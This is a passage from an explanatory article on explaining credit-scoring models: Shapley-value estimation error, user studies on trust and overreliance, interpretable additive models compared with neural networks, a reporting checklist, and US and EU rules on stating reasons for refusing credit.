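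The published points table also contains an error that weakens the comparison. In the version that includes sex, the applicant's seven entries add up to 243, above the 210 needed for approval, but the text underneath gives a total of 201 and says the bank refused the loan. If participants saw this version, anyone who checked the sum would have had a second reason to distrust the decision.

Each group had only 100 people, and everyone who considered the sexist decision could see from the introduction that the algorithm used the applicant's sex. People who considered it without any explanation had an average trust of 3.38, close to the Shapley group's. So trust may have differed because the points table reassured people about the discrimination and the chart didn't, rather than because the chart revealed it. John-Mathews warns that companies which choose explanations by how few complaints they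 produce will tend to choose ones that hide unfair decisions.

### How a wrong bar could cause either error

The exact rule in the FCA experiment and the visible price formula misled people without any estimation error. Estimation error could make the problem worse. Suppose the adviser recommends refusing an applicant mainly because of a missed payment, which the officer knows was the bank's mistake. If estimation error makes the bar for repayment burden the longest, and the officer has checked that the burden is high, the reasons will look right and the officer may accept bad advice. The officer may also reject good advice if the error makes the bar for a trivial feature the longest, because the reasons will look wrong.

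To see how much this might matter, suppose the second officer from the start of this section sees exact bars and overrides the adviser whenever the longest bar looks wrong. The officer overrides 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 8 of the 80 right ones, which gives the 84 correct decisions in the first table.

Now suppose the bars are estimates, and in a share e of charts the error makes a sensible reason look wrong or a wrong reason look sensible. The officer then overrides 8 + 64e right recommendations and 12 − 4e wrong ones, so the expected number of correct decisions is

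84 − 68e.

With e at 6%, the officer does no better than by following every recommendation. With e at 25%, the number of correct decisions falls to 67. Most of the loss comes from rejecting good advice. The number of correct decisions would be 84 − 4e if errors only hid reasons that deserved suspicion, but 84 − 64e if they only made sensible reasons look suspicious. The second kind of error does more harm because 72 of the 100 recommendations are right and have sensible reasons, so it usually leads the officer to reject a good recommendation.

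Real officers don't decide by a single bar, and many estimation errors wouldn't change which bar is longest. A lender may also lose much more from a bad loan than from wrongly refusing a good one. Errors that hide the flaw in a recommendation to accept would then matter more than they do here.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested how people respond to plainly unfaithful explanations. They recruited 327 people, 286 of whom gave valid answers, to judge whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judge the same tweets again with a classifier's help. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and the screen highlighted the four words that had influenced it most, four random words or none.

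Accuracy had the largest effect on trust. Participants rated the worst classifier at about 2.0 on a trust questionnaire whatever the explanation, while the best one scored 2.7 with either kind of highlighting and 3.0 with none. Fidelity affected reported trust only for the classifier with 76% accuracy, whose results are in the table. The last three columns show how often participants changed their answer when they could.

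| Highlighted words | Reported trust | Switched to the classifier's right answer | Switched to the classifier's wrong answer | Abandoned a wrong answer they shared with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% | 5% |
| Most influential | 2.6 | 27% | 12% | 9% |
| Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% | 19% |

Random words made people less willing to adopt right answers, the second of the two errors described above. They also led more people to reconsider wrong answers, so the loss of trust had some benefit. Each condition had only about 32 people, and Papenmeier and colleagues warn that these measures of behaviour vary widely.

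The 97% classifier produced the opposite pattern. Participants who saw its most influential words switched to its wrong answer in 36% of opportunities, compared with 17% for random words and 6% for no highlighting. Faithful explanations may have led people to accept a rare mistake. But each participant had only one chance to make this error, so the percentages are based on very few decisions.

### Estimation error and margins on the bars

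Random highlighting is a much cruder fault than a typical estimation error. Readers can often see that the word "the" didn't make a tweet offensive, whereas a chart of estimated Shapley values for a loan may give two plausible features the wrong ranks. Papenmeier and colleagues' results suggest how people react to reasons that look absurd, but not how they react to slightly wrong reasons that look sensible.

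The 2026 audit comes closer to addressing estimation error, because a neural network estimated the bars in its charts, much as in FastSHAP. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked the estimates against KernelSHAP with many samples and concluded that the charts differed because of the definitions rather than approximation. Their own figures cast doubt on this conclusion. The estimate and the reference agreed on the most important feature in only 63% of cases for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version, compared with between 80% and 90% for the other six.

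The two versions that raised confidence most also had the least accurate estimates. This suggests that people can feel confident with charts that often put the wrong feature first. It doesn't show that estimation error raised confidence, since the versions differ in many other ways and the single reference of average values raised confidence almost as much with 83% agreement. The comparison is also limited because the KernelSHAP reference was itself an estimate.

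None of the experiments in this section isolates the effect of estimation error. To isolate it, researchers would have to show people the same predictions from the same model, use the same value function, and vary only the accuracy of the bars. A network with six features would be suitable, because software can compute its exact Shapley values in seconds. One group would see exact bars, another would see bars estimated from a small sample, and a third would see no bars. The researchers would count how often each group followed right and wrong recommendations.

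A fourth group could see the same estimates with a margin of error on each bar. None of the experiments here tested this either. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that software can attach uncertainty estimates to an explanation, but they treated uncertainty as the same for all eight versions. For the lender's network with ten background cases, the bar for the missed payment would be labelled "18.6 points, give or take 7.0". The bar for short employment is at 14.9 points, so an officer could see that the difference between the two might be due to chance.

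Margins could keep an officer from rejecting some good advice over a bar that might be wrong. But an officer might misread the 7.0 as doubt about whether the borrower will default, when the network's output for this applicant is 73.1% no matter how badly the software estimates the bars. A very narrow margin might also lead an officer to trust a chart too much, because even an exact bar may not show what a correction would do.

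Testing this would take a fairly large experiment, because wrong advice is rare. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from 40% to 50%, the experiment would need nearly 400 wrong recommendations in each group. If each participant judged 20 cases and the adviser was wrong about four of them, each group would need about 100 people, and somewhat more because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

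## Using a model that can be explained exactly, or reporting the limits of an estimate

A lender can avoid estimation error by using an additive model, because software can calculate each input's contribution exactly from the formula. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should choose interpretable models like this one instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She also warns that data-entry errors are likely in models with many inputs. COMPAS, the rearrest score that US courts use, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does, and a defendant could check it by hand.

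The argument depends on the factual claim that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features. Rudin cites her own work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought significant improvements.

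Zest AI, which sells machine-learning credit models, replies in its white paper *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025) that interpretable models are almost always significantly less accurate. A lender with a less accurate model approves more people who cannot repay or rejects more people who would have repaid. The company says that switching to its kind of model has in many cases raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without raising the risk of default. That figure comes from its own work with lenders, whose old models may have been less accurate than an interpretable model has to be.

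### What an additive model costs in accuracy

*TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that compares methods on 51 data sets, none with more than 250,000 training cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, its error is 1 minus the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It measures how far a method falls short on each data set by

(method's error − lowest error of any method) / method's error

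and then averages over data sets. The table uses results for 99 methods from Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, a report dated 31 October. The foundation models are ready-trained networks like TabPFN, described earlier, which read the user's past cases alongside the new one. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model built from decision trees.

| Method | Type | Gap to the best: 38 classification data sets | Gap to the best: 13 regression data sets |
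|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| RealMLP, tuned | Neural network | 19.1% | 8.3% |
| CatBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| EBM, tuned | Additive | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| Linear, tuned | Additive, straight lines only | 33.1% | 38.8% |

If these averages applied to a single data set, a lender whose neural network had an AUC of 0.80 could expect roughly 0.79 from an EBM and 0.83 from LimiX-2, the best foundation model. Choosing the EBM would therefore lower the AUC by only about 0.01 compared with the neural network, but by about 0.04 compared with LimiX-2. For regression, the EBM's error is about 10% higher than the neural network's.

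The results don't support Rudin's claim for plain logistic regression, the linear model in the classification column. A scorecard that divides income into ranges should do better, because it can fit a curved relationship. Rudin also objects to comparisons on fixed data sets, because in a real project an analyst can learn from an interpretable model and improve the data. That is fair, but the analyst could then train an opaque model on the improved data too.

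The EBM's results may slightly overstate how well additive models perform. *TabArena* let a few EBM training runs exceed the one-hour limit. Its EBMs also probably include terms for pairs of features, because the standard EBM software adds them unless the user turns them off.

The performance gap between these models and the best method has also grown quickly. In the June 2025 results, tuned CatBoost was 7.8% behind the best method and the tuned EBM was 15.0% behind. By October 2026 the gaps were 16.9% and 21.2%, mainly because the comparison now included better foundation models.

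Results vary widely between data sets, which averages don't show. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared an EBM with two opaque models, a neural network and boosted trees, on six data sets. On a diabetes data set of 70,692 people, an EBM without pair terms had an AUC of 0.829, and both opaque models scored about 0.82. On the Adult data set, the EBM equalled the better opaque model at 0.928. But on bicycle rentals, its error was 99.8, compared with 40.6 for the better opaque model. Adding pair terms cut the EBM's error to 49.4. Koike did not tune the opaque models, which probably helped the EBM.

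*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also notes that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small data sets.

There is less evidence on credit. *FTFM* (2026) lists errors for CatBoost, RealMLP and three foundation models on separate data sets. On a large American Express data set, the errors range from 0.055 to 0.063, and RealMLP and CatBoost do best. On a data set for detecting bad customers, the errors range from 0.247 to 0.261. The advantage of foundation models may therefore be small for some lenders, but the comparison doesn't include an additive model.

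Lenders also predict the future from the past, whereas *TabArena* splits its data at random. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 142 data sets, some split by time or by group. Foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned traditional methods beat them on larger or grouped data. In Cheng and colleagues' newer table for this benchmark, more recent foundation models lead overall. The table's only additive model is the linear one, so to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using an EBM, a lender has to train both the EBM and the competing model on older loans and test them on later ones.

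### One small network per feature

A lender that wants an additive model can still use neural networks. In a neural additive model, each feature has its own small network, which turns that feature's value into one number. The model adds these numbers and a constant to get the log-odds of default. Training adjusts all the networks together so that the total fits data on past loans.

Suppose the lender records the repayment burden as a share x of income, and the small network for it has two hidden units:

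f(x) = 5 max(0, x − 0.2) − 5 max(0, x − 0.6)

A burden of up to 20% adds nothing to the log-odds. Above that, each 10 percentage points adds 0.5, until the contribution reaches 2 at 60% and stays there. A burden of 40% adds exactly 1. The lender can draw the whole curve by running this one network at each value.

Neural networks may not be the best way to build the curves. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) found neural additive models only marginally better than classical additive models, and worse on some data sets, while EBMs did well. A neural additive model with one extra network that received all the features also did well, but the lender would have to estimate Shapley values for that network's share of the prediction.

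Exact curves can also be hard to read. Koike argues that an EBM's curves are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. In his alternative, BAM, each term is a single smooth hill or valley over at most two features. With 15 such terms, BAM's error on bicycle rentals was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for the EBM without feature pairs and 49.4 for the EBM with them.

### Terms for pairs of features

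The lender's small network from the earlier sections needs only one pair term to become an additive model. Because a missed payment (A) and short employment (B) are each 0 or 1, its hidden unit, max(0, A + B − 1), is the same as the product AB, and the network's formula becomes

log-odds of default = −3 + 2C + 2AB

A chart with two bars describes this case completely: one bar of 2 for the high repayment burden (C), and one bar of 2 for the missed payment (A) and short employment (B) together. It shows the officer that correcting either A or B removes the full 2, which the ordinary Shapley chart of 1, 1 and 2 does not show.

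The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of features: 30 features have 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A lender can leave out most of them, but the default setting in Koike's EBM comparison allows five pair terms per feature, or 150 for 30 features. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose which terms to include. With only four chosen terms, an EBM ranked above XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on average across a collection of regression data sets. A lender can therefore use an opaque model to help design a transparent one, and make all its predictions with the transparent model.

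If the lender keeps the network, it can compute Shapley interaction values, which give pairs of features their own bars. For A and B, the software takes each coalition S that contains neither and calculates

v(S with A and B) − v(S with A) − v(S with B) + v(S)

The interaction value of two features is a weighted average, over the coalitions, of how much more the features add together than separately. Half of it is subtracted from each feature's own bar. In the network's log-odds, the difference is 2 for every coalition, so the bars for A and B each fall from 1 to 0, C's bar stays at 2, and the chart matches the formula.

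Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg proved the general result in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2023). If a model is a sum of terms that each involve at most n features, Shapley interaction values for groups of up to n features recover those terms. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1, so they describe a model completely only if it has no joint effects. The result holds for a single reference or the marginal average, but it can fail for the conditional average, as it did for the scorecard when features depended on each other.

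The probability of default needs one more term than the log-odds, because part of the rise appears only when all three features are present. The table gives the bars in percentage points, relative to an applicant with none of the features.

| Term | Singles only | Singles and pairs | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment (A) | 19.1 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Short employment (B) | 19.1 | −4.0 | 0 |
| High repayment burden (C) | 30.2 | 18.1 | 22.2 |
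| A and B | | 34.2 | 22.2 |
| A and C | | 12.0 | 0 |
| B and C | | 12.0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | | | 24.1 |

Each column adds up to 68.4, apart from rounding. The middle column spreads the three-way effect over the pairs and compensates with negative bars, even though a missed payment never lowers this network's prediction. Adding pairs can therefore make a chart more misleading if larger groups also matter, so a lender should check how well the terms reproduce the network before showing them to anyone.

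### A simple model that imitates the network

The lender could also train a scorecard to imitate the network. If it fits the log-odds for all eight types of applicant with equal weight, the best scorecard is

log-odds ≈ −3.5 + A + B + 2C

The imitation accounts for 86% of the variation in the network's log-odds. But with the lender's limit of −1, the two models disagree on two of the eight types of applicant. The imitation refuses applicants who have the burden and one other risk feature, while the network accepts them. For the applicant with all three features, the imitation gives 62.2% instead of the network's 73.1%, and correcting the missed payment lowers the imitation's log-odds by 1 but the network's by 2. The imitation's points explain the imitation exactly, but they explain the network only where the two models behave alike.

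Rudin argues that an explanation model which agrees with the original 90% of the time leaves people unable to trust either, since they can't know when the explanation is wrong. The argument goes too far for predictions, because the lender can run both models on each applicant and discard the explanation when they disagree. But this check can't detect when the models make the same prediction for different reasons. In an example Rudin gives, ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and that it may well not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history.

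The lender can make its decisions with the model that imitates the network, instead of the network. The explanations would then be exact, but the lender would lose whatever accuracy the network had added.

### What to report when the network stays

A lender that keeps the network can at least say what its bars mean and how uncertain they are. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes feature attributions, and stress that it is a proposal, not an agreed standard. The table fills in the checklist for the three-feature network. A lender would compute exact values for a model this small, but a 30-feature network would need the same entries.

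| Item | What the lender would state |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Credit network; probability of default, 73.1% for this applicant |
| Features and display | Three separate features; signed bars in percentage points |
| Background data | 80 past applicants, with an average prediction of 14.5% |
| Value function | Marginal average |
| Estimator | Random feature orders, each starting from a newly drawn past applicant |
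| Axioms | Exact values satisfy all four Shapley axioms; estimates may give identical features different bars |
| Sample and error | 420 orders, with the random seed; missed payment 19.4 points, give or take 2.0 |
| Sanity check | The bars change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones |
| Fidelity and stability | Bars compared with the effect of correcting each feature alone; rankings compared across repeated runs |
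| Known failures | A bar does not forecast a correction; missed payments and short employment tend to occur together |

The scale comes first because a bar of 2 could mean log-odds or percentage points. Nobody could recompute the bars without the background data and the value function, and Sarpong and Commey call such a result underdetermined. The estimator and the number of samples let an auditor repeat the calculation. The error range matters most to the officer. It should be a guaranteed bound, like those VeriSHAP computes, where the software can produce one.

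Sarpong and Commey's own credit example shows how easily a report can understate the error. They use an exact method with 1,000 reference cases to explain boosted trees with 14 features, and state that there is no sampling error. That is true for those 1,000 cases, but it leaves out the error from sampling them. In the lender's network, that error was about 0.7 points for the missed payment's bar.

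In the same example, infidelity is 0.012, measured by adding small random noise to the inputs. This low score is weak evidence that the explanation predicts the effect of correcting a missed payment, which changes the input from 1 to 0. The lender should test the explanation on the changes that officers make.

The checklist also helps when two charts disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both charts explain the same output for the same features, then that they use the same value function and baseline, and finally how far each is from an estimate that uses many more samples. Readers should treat the disagreement as a real difference between the methods only if it remains after these checks.

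An officer doesn't need to see most of this on a screen. The lender can keep the ten items in the model's documentation and show the officer the starting value, the bars with their margins, and the prediction after any correction the officer wants to try. The corrected prediction takes one run of the network and has no estimation error, but the checklist doesn't include it.

### Reasons for refusing credit

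US lenders must give accurate principal reasons for a refusal whether they use a paper scorecard or a neural network, which makes the choice of model a legal question. Zest AI concludes that lenders cannot use a model if they cannot accurately say which features triggered a refusal. Its opponents agree, and dispute only which models meet this requirement.

Zest AI's evidence is a 2022 study by FinRegLab and Stanford University, in which the most faithful tools for explaining credit decisions all used a version of SHAP. Zest AI's own product was among the tools, and the company acknowledges that the study did not use actual underwriting models. The study reported that some tools reliably identified features related to a refusal. But the law requires the principal reasons for a refusal, and a feature can be related to a refusal without being one of them.

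European law puts more weight on what the applicant can understand and contest. In *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) describe a case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A company had refused an Austrian consumer a mobile phone contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had given her a poor score. When she asked how the agency had calculated the score, it cited trade secrets. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that trade secrecy is not an absolute defence. Bauer and colleagues read the judgment as calling for an explanation of what she could change to get a different result.

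Two newer laws add to this right:

- The Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, lets an applicant whom a lender assessed by automated processing ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks.
- Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them.

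*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is therefore unclear how far a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before those dates, so the data protection and consumer credit rules matter more in late 2026.

Shapley bars alone would not satisfy the court's judgment as Bauer and colleagues read it. The lender would do better to run the network on each possible correction and tell the applicant that removing any one of the three risk features would have led to acceptance. Under the scorecard, the lender would say that only a lower repayment burden would have been enough. The US notice instead lists the principal reasons, and the ranking of the bars determines which ones the applicant reads.

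An unstable ranking would therefore change the reasons listed in the notice. In the earlier example of a notice with room for two reasons, estimates from 30 background cases wrongly ranked short employment above the missed payment about 9% of the time. If the lender drew new cases for each of 10,000 identical applicants, about 900 notices would list "short employment" instead of "missed payment". Any of those 900 applicants whose missed payment was the bank's mistake would have no reason to dispute it.

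Using the same 30 cases for everyone would make the notices consistent, but there would then be a 9% chance that all 10,000 were wrong. Fixing the random seed has the same drawback. A larger background reduces the error, and with 100 cases the chance of a reversal is about 1%.

Reasons that seem to conflict don't always indicate this problem. Chen and colleagues, who built the two-layer credit model described earlier, quote a credit agency that praised a consumer for low credit usage but also warned that having fewer than five accounts looked risky. They attribute the conflict to explanations computed after the fact. But an additive model, whose explanations are exact, could produce the same two messages if it gave points both for using little credit and for having more accounts. The consumer would need to see the points to know which change was worth making.

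Lenders have more time to compute the values for a refusal notice than for an officer's chart. US rules generally allow 30 days after a completed application, and VeriSHAP needed a little over two minutes per applicant to compute exact Shapley values for a credit network with 23 features. At that speed, one graphics processor could handle 10,000 refusals in about 15 days. If two exact values are equal or nearly equal, the lender can print both reasons.
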